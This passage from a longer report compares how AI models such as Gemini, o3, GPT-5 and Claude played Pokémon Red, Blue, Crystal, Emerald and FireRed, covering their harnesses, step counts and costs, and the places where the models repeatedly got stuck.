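The two helpers matter more. Their prompts were fairly general, but Zhang added each one while Gemini was struggling with a particular puzzle. Zhang had not published the full prompts by the time of the first win, so outsiders could not check how general the advice was.

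One viewer defended the interventions as realistic, arguing that companies that use AI also employ developers who notice where it fails and add special handling. This is a reasonable view if the question is what a model and a developer can do together, but it doesn't help much in judging what the model can do by itself.

The second run removed most of these doubts. Zhang promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system made it impossible for Gemini to continue, in which case he would fix the problem and start the game over. He said he might wait weeks before deciding that this had happened. Gemini finished without such a reset. The run also settled one viewer's worry that changes made late in the first run might have broken something the model needed earlier in the game. However, Zhang had designed the harness knowing where the first run had got stuck, and it already included a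 helper for boulder puzzles when Gemini reached Victory Road the second time.

### The dispute over Claude

Google's managers were following the stream before the win. In April 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, product lead for Google AI Studio, announced that Gemini had its fifth badge and that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, joked that the company was working on Artificial Pokémon Intelligence. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes both men, and also quotes Pichai celebrating the win in May.

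*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an essay from April 2025, estimates that Gemini had got nearly twice as far in the game as Claude with about a third as many actions, some 68,000 compared with 215,000. It argues that the two runs can't show which model is better, because both models were poor at reading the screen and Gemini's harness gave it a map and much more detailed text labels. When a Reddit user asked Zhang why Gemini was so much more successful, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." On his About page, he asks viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

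One commenter called the criticism a straw man, since Kilpatrick had mentioned the harness himself and nobody had claimed that the streams were a rigorous test. He asked why getting this far with a fairly light harness shouldn't count as a win. This defense is fair to Kilpatrick, but most people who saw the announcement probably took it as a comparison of two models despite his caveat. By the time of the win, press reports such as TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* were explaining that the models had used different tools.

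People also disagreed about which harness helped more with navigation. The essay suggests that Claude arguably had the better tool, because its navigator reliably took the character to any valid tile. Another commenter objected that this only worked within the current screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a long wall, whereas Gemini could name a destination halfway across the map. Gemini's pathfinder wasn't allowed to enter unexplored tiles, but it could probably cross an explored maze in a turn or two when the same maze took Claude all day. A faster crossing also gives the model less time to forget its reason for crossing. The commenter's argument seems stronger for large caves, where Claude lost most of its time.

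A fairer comparison would put both models in the same harness. *Research Notes* describes an informal test of this kind from April 2025, which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 with the basic harness that Hershey had published. The tester's early impression was that Gemini was slightly better at identifying objects and noticeably better at making its own map, while Claude gave up on mistaken objectives sooner. The differences were fairly subtle. Without a more refined harness, all three models had trouble just getting out of the bedroom where the game begins.

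These are one person's impressions, but they fit what Zhang himself said. The harness probably accounts for most of Gemini's lead over Claude in the spring of 2025. By the essay's estimate, measuring the rest properly would take at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, and there would be newer models by then.

### Later runs with less help

Zhang kept the stream going and gradually removed aids. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report mentioned his plan to let the model create its own tools instead of giving it ready-made ones. Gemini 3 Pro later did this in Pokémon Crystal, writing a tool for entering long button sequences, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*.

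Researchers have also mentioned a completion by Gemini 3 Pro in 173 hours, without naming the game. There is no good evidence that it was Pokémon Blue. The model's best-known completion is of Pokémon Crystal, which Zhang streamed as a race against Gemini 2.5 Pro and wrote up in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to a second-hand summary in Quantum Zeitgeist, Gemini 3 Pro took 17 days, or about 408 hours, including an optional fight against a hidden boss, which doesn't obviously match the 173 hours either. That figure might be the time to an earlier point in the same run, or it might come from another run. Without knowing the game and the aids, we can't compare it with the 406.5 hours of the second Blue run or with other results.

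Gemini won Pokémon Blue again in about March 2026, and this win is more informative because Zhang had removed the minimap, the prepared tools for pathfinding and boulder puzzles, and the data on which tiles the character can walk on. Gemini could still write Python scripts to find its own routes. A long-time viewer of the Claude stream describes this harness as comparable to Claude's. The evidence for this run is weaker than for the 2025 runs, since the viewer relied on notes on the Twitch page and could not quickly find any other public record.

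Whether the two harnesses were comparable depends on how one counts the scripts. Claude still had its overlay of walkable tiles, which Gemini lacked, but a script could plan a route across an entire map, unlike Claude's navigator. Gemini had to write the script itself and give it a correct description of the walls. If Gemini had misread the screen, the script would have sent it into a wall. Writing and using such a script is much more the model's own work than calling a helper that a developer has built and supplied with a map.

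The main objection to the first win was that Gemini relied on the map and the helpers. The 2026 run shows that a later Gemini model could finish without them, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done so a year earlier, when it could barely read the screen. With roughly similar aids, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Red about two months after the 2026 Gemini win, a much smaller gap than the year between the two companies' first wins.

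## How did OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 play Pokémon Red?

Two OpenAI models finished Pokémon Red in the summer of 2025, both on the Twitch stream GPT Plays Pokémon. The first was o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which took 18,184 steps. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, took 6,470 steps. Most of the numbers for these runs come from viewers and from gaming and technology news sites, so they are harder to check than Google's numbers for Gemini.

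### The stream and its developer

Jonathan Verron, a freelance developer who goes by Clad3815 online, built GPT Plays Pokémon after Claude's stream made the idea popular. In *Livestream*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the o3 run, one user thought OpenAI had made the stream and offered the team two weeks of free help with the software. Another user replied that OpenAI had not made it and suggested contacting its creator.

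Mint reports that the labs later gave the independent developers some support, and that OpenAI employees had the stream running on a television in their office for a time. The support apparently includes free use of OpenAI's models, which would otherwise be expensive for these runs. About 3,000 steps into the o3 run, a forum user estimated that an average step took 20,000 tokens of new input, 40,000 tokens of cached input (text that OpenAI had already processed and charged less for) and 1,500 tokens of output. At the prices the user applied, those steps would have cost $1,080, and the whole run about $6,500 at the same rate.

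### From the first badge to the Champion

| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 May 2025 | August 2025 |
| First badge | 710 steps, about 12 hours | No figure |
| Second badge | Within about 80 hours | No figure |
| Third badge | Within about 150 hours | No figure |
| Fourth badge | Over 10,000 steps | 3,985 steps |
| Eighth badge | No figure | Within about a week |
| Finish | 18,184 steps, over 15 days | 6,470 steps, about 7 days |

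Dexerto's *OpenAI is playing Pokemon Red live on Twitch* gives the date o3 started playing. The model chose Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, which Nintendo Life (2025) calls the best choice for the first two gyms because its grass moves are strong against both. It won the first badge in half a day, then slowed down, and Nintendo Life mocked it for needing 80 hours to win two badges. After almost 150 hours, it had three badges and was struggling in Rock Tunnel, according to Popverse's *There's an AI currently playing Pokémon Red on Twitch*. Popverse doubted that o3 would do better than people unless it sped up.

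o3 then sped up, taking a little over 200 hours to get through the other five badges, the Elite Four and the Champion. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* puts the total at more than 15 days, close to the 16 days the Twitch crowd needed in 2014. If o3 played without long breaks, it finished around 11 or 12 June. The Manifold market on whether another model would beat Red before Claude resolved to yes on 12 June, probably because of this run.

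GPT-5 started playing shortly after its release. MeinMMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* gives the step counts for the first four badges, but it is a machine translation that credits a Spanish site, 3DJuegos, so its numbers are at best second-hand. It also claims that an earlier version of ChatGPT had "failed miserably" at the game, which can't refer to o3 if TechRadar is right that o3 finished. When MeinMMO wrote about the run, GPT-5 had been streaming for over seven days and had all eight badges. FinalBoss' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Speedruns Pokémon* puts GPT-5 in Victory Road after a week, with five battles left. TechRadar's "around seven days" for the whole game is therefore probably a little too low.

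The fourth-badge figures still show where GPT-5 gained on o3. For the first four badges, o3 needed at least two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5, and for the rest of the game it needed up to 3.3 times as many. Unless o3's "over 10,000" steps to the fourth badge were far more than 10,000, GPT-5 was much more efficient in both halves. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from one place where o3 got stuck, as Claude Opus 4.5 did over a single key in Silph Co.

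### What the harness gave the models

Karten and colleagues compare several harnesses as they stood in mid-2025, including GPT Plays Pokémon. In that harness, the model received a screenshot along with its location, its party's statistics, its money and the colours of the tiles. It could press buttons and use a minimap it built itself. For memory, it had a notepad and a list of goals. It had no further training for the task.

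GPT seems to have had less help with navigation than Claude or Gemini, because the comparison lists neither walkable tiles nor a pathfinding tool for it. The model presumably had to work out where the walls were from the screenshot and the tile colours, then steer around them itself. However, its minimap gave it a record of places beyond the current screen, which Claude's harness did not provide.

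Viewers could see several of these parts at work. During the o3 run, Dexerto reported that the goal of finishing the game was split into smaller objectives, and that the screen showed the reasoning for each decision. MeinMMO noted that GPT-5's stream also had windows for its reasoning, next goals and minimap. So the two runs had at least the same general design.

Some users in the forum thread criticized that design. The user who had offered free help thought the harness sent too much raw data to a single model in every step, and suggested having a separate model turn the picture into a table of tiles so that o3 could reason about text. They also had not seen o3 keep a proper list of important places and of the characters it had talked to, and wanted one in place of a few simple memory entries. Another user suggested that o3 should only set goals and let a faster model press the buttons.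 Both users were judging from the stream, since they did not have the code.

It is less clear how many buttons the models could press in one step. Skilled human players in Pleines and colleagues' study needed about 11,200 presses just to reach Cerulean City. GPT-5 finished the entire game in little more than half that many steps, so many of its steps must have contained several presses. The same is almost certainly true of o3, which had beaten the first gym by step 710, although some forum users had the impression that it usually sent one press at a time, and one complained that it used 50,000 tokens to press A.

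TechRadar mistakes the totals for the number of steps the character walked. TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* repeats the totals and adds that a human speedrunner could apparently finish in about 2,000 steps, but it doesn't explain what counts as a step. The comparison is meaningless if it counts button presses or tiles crossed for the human but cycles of reasoning for the model.

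The evidence also conflicts on whether a second prompt or model checked o3's play, as critic models did on the Claude and Gemini streams. One forum user guessed from the token numbers that the harness had a separate prompt asking where things had gone wrong. Karten and colleagues write that the Claude, GPT and Gemini streams had no explicit mechanism for a model to evaluate its own decisions, but they are wrong about Claude and Gemini, so their claim is weak evidence about GPT. MeinMMO describes GPT-5 as self-critical because it analysed its mistakes and changed its strategy, but a model can do this in its ordinary reasoning without a separate critic.

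### Why did GPT-5 need fewer steps?

TweakTown says GPT-5 did better because it hallucinated far less than o3, had better spatial skills, and was better at planning and pursuing objectives. The article introduces these explanations with "apparently" and gives no measurements. It cites Reddit and TechRadar, but the TechRadar article contains none of the three. They are best read as commentators' impressions, unlike the step and day totals, which someone counted.

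The impression about spatial skills has the most support, at least for o3. Forum users watched it walk six tiles left and right for five minutes and bump into the same wall for ten minutes. One thought it kept turning the map upside down or back to front. Its trouble in Rock Tunnel would also fit this impression. But these are selected moments from one run, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often GPT-5 did the same things.

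To compare how often the two models hallucinated, someone would have to count the false statements in the reasoning from both runs. This should be possible because the stream displayed the reasoning. MeinMMO described GPT-5 correcting itself, but a model could recover well from mistakes while still making many of them. One forum user thought that o3 planned too much, constantly planning routes "to its own detriment".

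The three explanations also overlap. For example, a model might mistake a doorway for a wall, write in its notes that the room has no exit, and spend 200 steps looking for another way out. A viewer could call this a hallucination, a failure of spatial reasoning or a bad plan. Counting the steps lost to each kind of mistake would require rules for dividing up cases like this.

Relying on one very strong Pokémon can be ruled out as the main cause of GPT-5's success, because o3 had done much the same with an over-levelled Nidoking. A Reddit comment quoted by TechRadar had credited GPT-5's success to this tactic.

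A more serious possibility is that Verron improved the harness between June and August. He had just watched o3 play the whole game and would have known where the software had failed. The general design was similar in both runs, but none of the reports on GPT-5's win says whether the details were the same. For example, if the harness let GPT-5 queue longer sequences of button presses than o3 could, its step count would fall without any improvement in its decisions.

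By TechRadar's figures, o3 took at least 71 seconds per step on average and GPT-5 took about 93. Because its steps were slower, GPT-5 was only about twice as fast as o3 in days, even though o3 took nearly three times as many steps. The slower steps are some evidence that GPT-5 entered longer button sequences, but longer reasoning or a slower connection to the model could also explain them. The emulator paused while the model was thinking, so GPT-5 could take its time over a step without anything happening in the game.

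The harness can have an effect of this size. In the April 2025 test in *Research Notes*, o3 had trouble leaving the first bedroom with Hershey's basic harness. The next month, it started a run with Verron's harness that ended when it beat the Champion. This comparison is rough because the April test was much shorter.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a cleaner example, using a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a set of 2D puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The benchmark's official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to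 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in attributing low scores to the harness, but the model was the same in both conditions, unlike in the two Pokémon runs.

If Verron's harness handled o3's past reasoning differently from GPT-5's, that alone might account for much of the gain, though there is no evidence that the handling differed. The most direct test would be to run o3 again in the August harness, preferably several times.

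GPT-5 was probably the better player. Its gain over o3 was large and appeared in both halves of the game, and the two models had similar information. But two runs are too few to conclude that GPT-5 was three times better, and no one has shown how much of the improvement came from fewer hallucinations, better spatial skills or better planning.

### Later OpenAI models

After the win, Verron moved GPT-5 to Pokémon Crystal. Later OpenAI models do not seem to have gone back to the original Red. Karten and colleagues list full playthroughs of Crystal and Emerald for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but none of Red.

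Later GPT models have come closest to repeating these runs in Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red with the same region and largely the same story. Viewers report that GPT-5.5 finished it in about 51 hours with a lot of help from its harness. OpenAI, citing Verron's stream, says GPT-5.6 Sol then finished it with a vision-only harness. Sol therefore played without the coordinates, party statistics and tile colours that o3 and GPT-5 had received as text.

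Outsiders can inspect some of the software for the remake. MeshKore's *gpt-play-pokemon-firered* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI projects, links to code that Clad3815 published on GitHub. The entry lists the project's last activity as February 2026, five months before OpenAI reported the vision-only win, so the published version may not be the one GPT-5.6 Sol used. The code also can't show what changed between o3's run and GPT-5's, since both took place in 2025 on the older game.

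## What happened when models moved to later games?

After their models finished Red and Blue, Zhang and Verron moved on to other Pokémon games. By July 2026, language models had finished Pokémon Crystal, the remake FireRed and a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow. They had probably finished Pokémon Emerald too. Each row in the table describes a single run, except the row for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

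| Game | Model | When | Harness | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Legacy, hard mode | Gemini, probably 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | Model builds its own tools | Finished | Elite Four |
| Crystal | GPT-5 | After August 2025 | Verron's | Reportedly finished in 9,517 moves | Not reported |
| Crystal | Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Model builds its own tools | 16 badges and the hidden boss in 17 days | Switch puzzle in Goldenrod City |
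| Crystal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late 2025 | Same as Gemini 3 Pro | Four badges | Olivine Lighthouse |
| Crystal and Emerald | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | By March 2026 | Verron's | Listed as full playthroughs | Not reported |
| FireRed | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | A lot of help | Finished in about 51 hours | Not reported |
| FireRed | Claude Fable 5 | By June 2026 | Vision-only | Finished, according to Anthropic | Not reported |
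| FireRed | GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Vision-only | Finished, according to OpenAI | Not reported |

### Yellow Legacy: harder battles

Zhang had Gemini play Yellow Legacy, a ROM hack of Pokémon Yellow, on hard mode. Yellow is a later version of Red and Blue with the same region and much the same story, so the route is mostly familiar and the added difficulty lies mainly in the battles.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of this run, and Zhang, one of its co-authors, developed the stream. For Pokémon Blue, he had designed the pathfinder and the boulder helper. From Yellow Legacy onward, he replaced them with general tools that let Gemini define its own helpers, run code and edit its notepad. Gemini kept changing its helpers and scripts until the end of the run, and most of the changes were to a few that handled navigation and battles.

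Gemini challenged the Elite Four around 20 times, reached the Champion four times and won the last of those fights. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, with 18 attempts against Lorelei, the first of the four, but 20 against Bruno, whom the player can normally fight only after beating her. Between turns 138,119 and 160,511, Gemini repeatedly rewrote the instructions for the helper that advised it in battle. It started with a long chain of rules for rejecting bad moves and ended with a main helper that passed particular questions to smaller ones. The rewriting may have helped, but Gemini could also have won because its party had improved or it got lucky on the last attempt.

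Gemini took more than 160,000 turns, compared with 36,801 steps in the second Blue run, but its turns were much quicker. On 29 August, it spent 1,003 turns on a failed attempt to fly to the Power Plant. That took about three and a half hours, or less than 13 seconds a turn, while a step in the second Blue run took about 40 seconds. Karten and colleagues date the win to August, so Gemini either beat the Champion in the last few days of the month or had already won and kept playing.

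### Crystal: a second region

Pokémon Crystal came out in 2000 for the Game Boy Color. The player first travels through a new region, Johto, which has eight gyms, an Elite Four and a Champion. The player can then go back to Kanto, the region of the first games, and win eight more badges. The game ends with an optional fight against a hidden boss called Red. TechRadar says the return to Kanto gives Crystal double the content of its predecessor.

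The errands are also longer. Crystal has more compulsory story events than Gold and Silver, which it is based on, according to notes for a tool-assisted speedrun on the site TASVideos. The notes mention the Squirtbottle, a watering can that the player must fetch to clear the road of a Pokémon disguised as a tree. The obstacle is similar to the tree outside Cerulean City in Red, so a model that has learned from guides to Red that Cut removes trees could easily make the mistake of trying Cut here.

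In late 2025, Zhang ran Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro through Crystal at the same time. Both used the same harness, so the race compares the two models better than the other streams do. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns and with about 60% fewer tokens. It later won all 16 badges and beat Red after a seven-hour final battle, according to Quantum Zeitgeist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four badges.

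Aigazine, a weaker source, puts the win over Red at about turn 24,178. This fits the paper, which says Gemini was working on the Battle Tower, an optional series of battles, from about turn 30,000. But Aigazine also claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game at turn 42,108, which can't be right if that model had only four badges. The writer may have misread a chart of the race, taking the end of the older model's line for a win.

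Much of the gap between the models came from the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous. When it ran out of safer options, it stepped into one, which turned out to be the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its wrong assumptions and went in circles. It took 16,403 turns to get its fourth badge, though it isn't clear whether that count begins at the lighthouse or at the start of the game.

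Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Gemini 3 Pro was at least twice as fast as Gemini 2.5 Pro and estimates that it was eight times as fast. The higher estimate presumably depends on a guess about how long Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed to win the 12 badges it never won. Each model had only one run, so it is hard to say what would have happened if the older model had accidentally fallen into a pit.

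Gemini also got stuck for days in the Goldenrod Underground, where the player has to work out which switches open which shutters. It made a truth table of what each combination of switches did, but it had missed a hint by skipping a character's dialogue after a battle. The model was probably Gemini 3 Pro, since the puzzle comes after the seventh badge.

It is unclear exactly when Gemini finished Crystal. Karten and colleagues give November 2025, but Google only released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, so a 17-day run can't have ended that month unless Zhang had early access. The November date may refer to the win over the Champion, about halfway through the game. That win could also explain the 173-hour completion that researchers have mentioned without naming the game, since 173 hours is just over a week.

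The paper is also inconsistent about how well Gemini fought. According to the abstract, Gemini finished Crystal "without a lost battle", but the results section claims only that it lost no end-game battle. Even if only the narrower claim is true, that is a big change from the roughly 20 attempts at the Elite Four in Yellow Legacy, though the opponents and possibly the model were different.

According to a passage from Zhang's *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* quoted by a forum user, the 17 days included long periods when Gemini 3 Pro was overloaded and could not respond. Another forum user estimated that the run cost $22,560. This is almost certainly too high, because the user priced all 1.88 billion tokens as output. The total works out to nearly 78,000 tokens per turn, and most of those must have been input tokens, which are cheaper.

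GPT-5's run is much less well documented. The blog post *GPT-5 Conquers Pokémon Crystal & Google Translate Gets Gemini-Powered Upgrade* reports that it finished in 9,517 moves and 202 hours. That is about 76 seconds per move, so a "move" must be a step rather than a button press. The numbers are plausible next to the 6,470 steps that GPT-5 took for Red. The post doesn't make clear whether GPT-5 went on to Kanto or stopped after the Champion. If it started soon after its August win, it probably finished Crystal before Gemini did.

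### Emerald: mostly tests of the opening

Pokémon Emerald came out in 2004 for the Game Boy Advance. It takes place in Hoenn, a region with its own map, so knowledge of Kanto doesn't help a model.

There is little evidence about full runs. *The PokeAgent Challenge* lists the playthroughs by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 among other projects' work but does not describe them. The Gemini experiments in *Continual Harness* went further than the Emerald competition's speedrun track but stopped at the third gym, which the fastest human players beat about an hour into the game.

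These experiments tested whether a model could take over the work that Zhang had done on his stream. In the simplest setup, Gemini received screenshots, a text map of the area on the screen and general instructions, and could press buttons. Another setup added a second instance of the same model, which the researchers called a Refiner. The Refiner regularly read through the recent steps and checked for problems such as walking in loops, failed tool calls or stalled goals. It then edited the player's instructions, helpers, scripts and notes while the game continued.

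Each setup got at least three runs, unlike the streams. Gemini 3 Pro reached all 31 milestones up to the third badge at a median cost of $130 with the Refiner, and 98% of them for $215 without it, so the Refiner mostly made the run cheaper. It did little for Gemini 3 Flash, raising progress from 77% to 80% in its best version. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, did worse with the Refiner than without it, presumably because a weak model can generate bad guidance and then follow it.

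Gemini 3 Pro got surprisingly far in the simplest setup, given that leading models in the competition had made effectively no progress on Emerald without a harness. The text map probably explains part of the difference. One paper calls this harness minimal, but its map, taken from the emulator's memory, showed walls, walkable tiles and characters, so the model didn't have to find them in the picture. The emulator also moved forward by a fixed interval of about two seconds per step, whereas in the competition the game kept running while the model was thinking.

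Gemini still needed fewer button presses with the harness that Zhang's team had built by hand than with the one it improved for itself. The hand-built harness included pathfinding and a damage calculator. The Refiner's changes had made up more than half of the difference, and most of the rest came from gyms with a lot of dialogue and from longer battles.

### Crystal from raw screenshots in 2025

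All the Gemini runs above gave the model some text about the game. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested what models could do without it. (The lead author is Alex Zhang of Princeton, not the Joel Zhang who runs the Gemini stream.) The test set had ten games from the 1990s and around 2000, three of them kept secret. Models received raw game frames, a description of the controls and the goal, and a scratchpad for notes. The rules banned maps, overlays and anything read from the game's memory.

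Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall scores, at 0.48%. Each reached the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land and scored zero in the other nine games. In Pokémon Crystal, one of those nine, GPT-4o completed 0.9% of the game but soon forgot its first errand, which was to deliver a package. The other six models completed 0%. A model scored zero if it didn't reach the first checkpoint, even if it had moved.

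Many of the games move too fast for a model that needs several seconds to reply, but Pokémon Crystal waits for the player, so speed can't explain the results there. The interface was not the cause either, since one of the researchers could play the first levels of several games through it. In a separate test with simple mazes, Claude solved eight out of ten and Gemini solved five, so the models had trouble moving around on a grid even outside a game.

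The scores are from single runs, and the researchers ended a run if a model made too little progress, so the scores don't show what a model might have done in a month. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue the same month the benchmark came out. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools and overlays on the Gemini stream, and to changes its developer made during the run.

### FireRed from screenshots in 2026

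In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and announced that it had finished Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". FireRed adds a trip to a group of islands after the seventh gym. Its Game Boy Advance picture is also larger and more colourful than the original Red's, which may make it easier for a model to read.

Anthropic's published evidence was a 52-second time-lapse video. Its caption states that Claude played from start to finish using only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. ThePrint's *Anthropic's most powerful AI model can win a Pokémon game* (2026) repeated the claim and added that the model had no access to guides. As far as anyone knows, the harness provided none, but the model's training data probably included many guides to the game.

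As *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* points out, Anthropic did not publish:

- the code of the harness, or what it meant by "minimal";
- the number of steps or tokens;
- the cost;
- the number of attempts.

The number of attempts matters most for judging the model's reliability. If Fable 5 finished on its only attempt, it can probably do it again, but the same video could also show the one success in ten attempts. Without the code, nobody can tell how the harness handled memory. A full game doesn't fit into a context window, so Claude must have had notes, summaries or both, but neither is mentioned in the caption. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that access to memory files improved Fable 5's play in Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. If the FireRed harness had files like these, they may have helped a lot.

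The cost was probably not trivial. In an independent blogger's test, 2,000 decisions by the same model cost $93.87 (Hu, 2026, *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*), and the streams' full playthroughs have taken several times as many steps.

Anthropic also states in its caption that earlier Claude models needed "a complex helper harness". This slightly overstates the complexity of the Claude stream's harness, which viewers had praised for its simplicity. Only weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Red with a short-range navigator, an overlay of walkable tiles and text from the game's memory. Removing all three is still a real change.

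There are good reasons to believe Fable 5 did finish the game. Vision had already improved noticeably in Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished the same game with a vision-only harness by July. OpenAI's result is somewhat easier to trust because outsiders could watch it on Verron's public stream. Hu has also had Fable 5 play FireRed from screenshots and, in *The Brave Wanderer*, a ROM hack for which it could not have memorised a guide.

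In 2025, *VideoGameBench* tested seven models, and only one reached the first checkpoint of Crystal. A year later, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished a whole game. This is a very large improvement, though the conditions were not the same. Better harnesses can't explain all of it, because these two models received less help than the ones that had finished Red and Blue.

Newer models may have gone further, but it is unconfirmed whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, or Gemini 4 has finished a Pokémon game. What the Claude stream played after Red is also unconfirmed.

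## Where do the models get stuck, and why?

Models spend most of the steps in a long run in a few places, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion. The fullest accounts of these delays come from viewers who watched the Claude stream for weeks and wrote down what the model was doing.

Models get stuck in at least four ways. A model may fail to make out a tile. It may see the tile but not recognise what it is for. It may lose track of where it is or what it has already changed. Or it may search without a method, repeating the same attempts and missing the one that would work. Each problem needs a different remedy, so better vision, for example, won't help a model that has forgotten which ladder it took.

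| Place | Model | Time lost | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Moon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 hours in one run, 69 in another | Lost track of where it had been |
| Tree at the Celadon gym | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 8,000 steps, or four days | Did not perceive the tree |
| Arrows in the Rocket Hideout | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 9,000 steps | Searched only towards the goal |
| Silph Co. | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just over 50,000 steps | Did not recognise the key as an item worth having |
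| Pokémon Mansion | Claude Opus 4.5 | 112,000 steps | Lost track of which barriers were open |
| Victory Road | Claude Opus 4.6 | Months, without getting through | Disputed |

The causes given here are judgments based on what viewers saw on the screen and read in the model's reasoning. Usually more than one cause contributed.

### Mt. Moon

The most obvious route through Mt. Moon is a trap, and the right one is longer. Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept taking the obvious route because it was closer, and needed 78 hours to get out. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* gives nearly 80 hours and adds that Claude got out when it found the ladder it needed. In the run that took 69 hours, the critic model ended the loop by flagging it.

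The harness gave Claude its location and marked the tiles it could walk on, so poor vision was not the main problem here. Claude still inched along solid walls looking for exits and tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten. One viewer saw it reach a ladder it had rarely got to before, then decide to go back and check one it had seen hundreds of times. Claude wrote in its notes that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" in the eastern wall, but it tried the wall again whenever it came past. According to the same viewer, Claude's short-term memory did not last for even one lap of the cave.

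The game's place names also confused Claude. The roads on both sides of the cave are called Route 4, so Claude concluded that it could stay on Route 4 and walk around the mountain. It began letting its whole party faint on purpose to return to a Pokémon Center outside. Engadget describes this as one of Claude's more novel ways to escape the cave. The viewer was less impressed, because Claude did it even when it was well on its way to the real exit.

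Opus 4.5 later crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), an essay that Bradshaw edited and a friend of his mostly wrote. Bradshaw estimated that 3.7 Sonnet took 10,000 steps in 40 hours, so its 78 hours in Mt. Moon come to nearly 20,000 steps. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Viewers thought Opus 4.5 was much better at noticing that it was repeating itself and at following its own written directions, abilities that 3.7 Sonnet had lacked in the cave.

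### Trees that look like other trees

After Mt. Moon, 3.7 Sonnet had trouble with places that most players pass without noticing, some of which *Research Notes* lists. In Cerulean City, the way forward is through a burgled house. Claude marked the house as explored without seeing the back half, where the exit is, and spent days looking elsewhere. It then took days to find the ship in Vermilion City. Claude had read that it should walk "up the gangplank", so it wrote a note to press up near the ship, when it needed to walk down.

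Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed to cut the tree at the gym in Vermilion City, which stands by itself, but it could not identify the one on the road east of Cerulean, which differs only slightly from the ordinary trees around it. *Research Notes* blames bad vision for ending the run's progress there. Testing the trees one by one would have been slow, since in Pokémon Red nothing happens when the player presses A in front of one. One commenter had been testing models on FireRed, where pressing A is enough to test a tree, and thought this feature might have got Claude past this point.

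Gemini's harness labelled these trees in its map, so Gemini did not have to find them by eye. The same discussion includes a report that Gemini could sometimes pick out the right tree from a screenshot, which Claude never did. Because the trees were labelled, viewers can't tell from the stream how much this ability helped.

Opus 4.5 had the same problem again at the gym in Celadon City. It circled the building and kept trying to get through the walls. It knew that Cut had something to do with getting in, but it hadn't identified the tree it needed to cut, so it also tried to use the move on the gym's roof.

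But the tree was large and clear enough for Opus 4.5 to see. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes Claude walking past it while looking for an open path, then spotting it minutes later on the way back, when it was no longer looking for one. The essay compares this to a well-known experiment in which people watching a basketball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. So this was a failure of perception, but what Claude perceived depended on what it was looking for. Once inside the gym, Claude took a few more hours to notice the trees in front of the gym leader.

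### The arrows in the Rocket Hideout

Each spin tile in the Rocket Hideout slides the player in the direction of its arrow, often a long way. The player has to work out which tiles to use and in what order.

Opus 4.5 got stuck at a spot where the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to its left, both pointing left, while the lift it was looking for was to the right. It reached this spot dozens of times, but viewers counted fewer than five visits on which it seemed to notice the arrows. Instead, it mistook the grey wall on the right for the lift. It also tried to step onto some green boxes, mistaking them for arrow tiles, though it could usually tell the two apart when it was further from the goal.

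Claude got stuck here partly because it again missed something it wasn't looking for, but also because its search method was to always move towards the goal. That works well in a field or a street, where the direct route is usually open. It fails in a maze that requires a detour, and retrying the same direction from the same place doesn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same tendency in this building, despite a map that labelled every arrow tile it had seen, so better vision alone probably wouldn't have been enough for Claude either. A simple rule, such as trying every exit from a room once before trying any of them twice, would have sent Claude left on an early visit.

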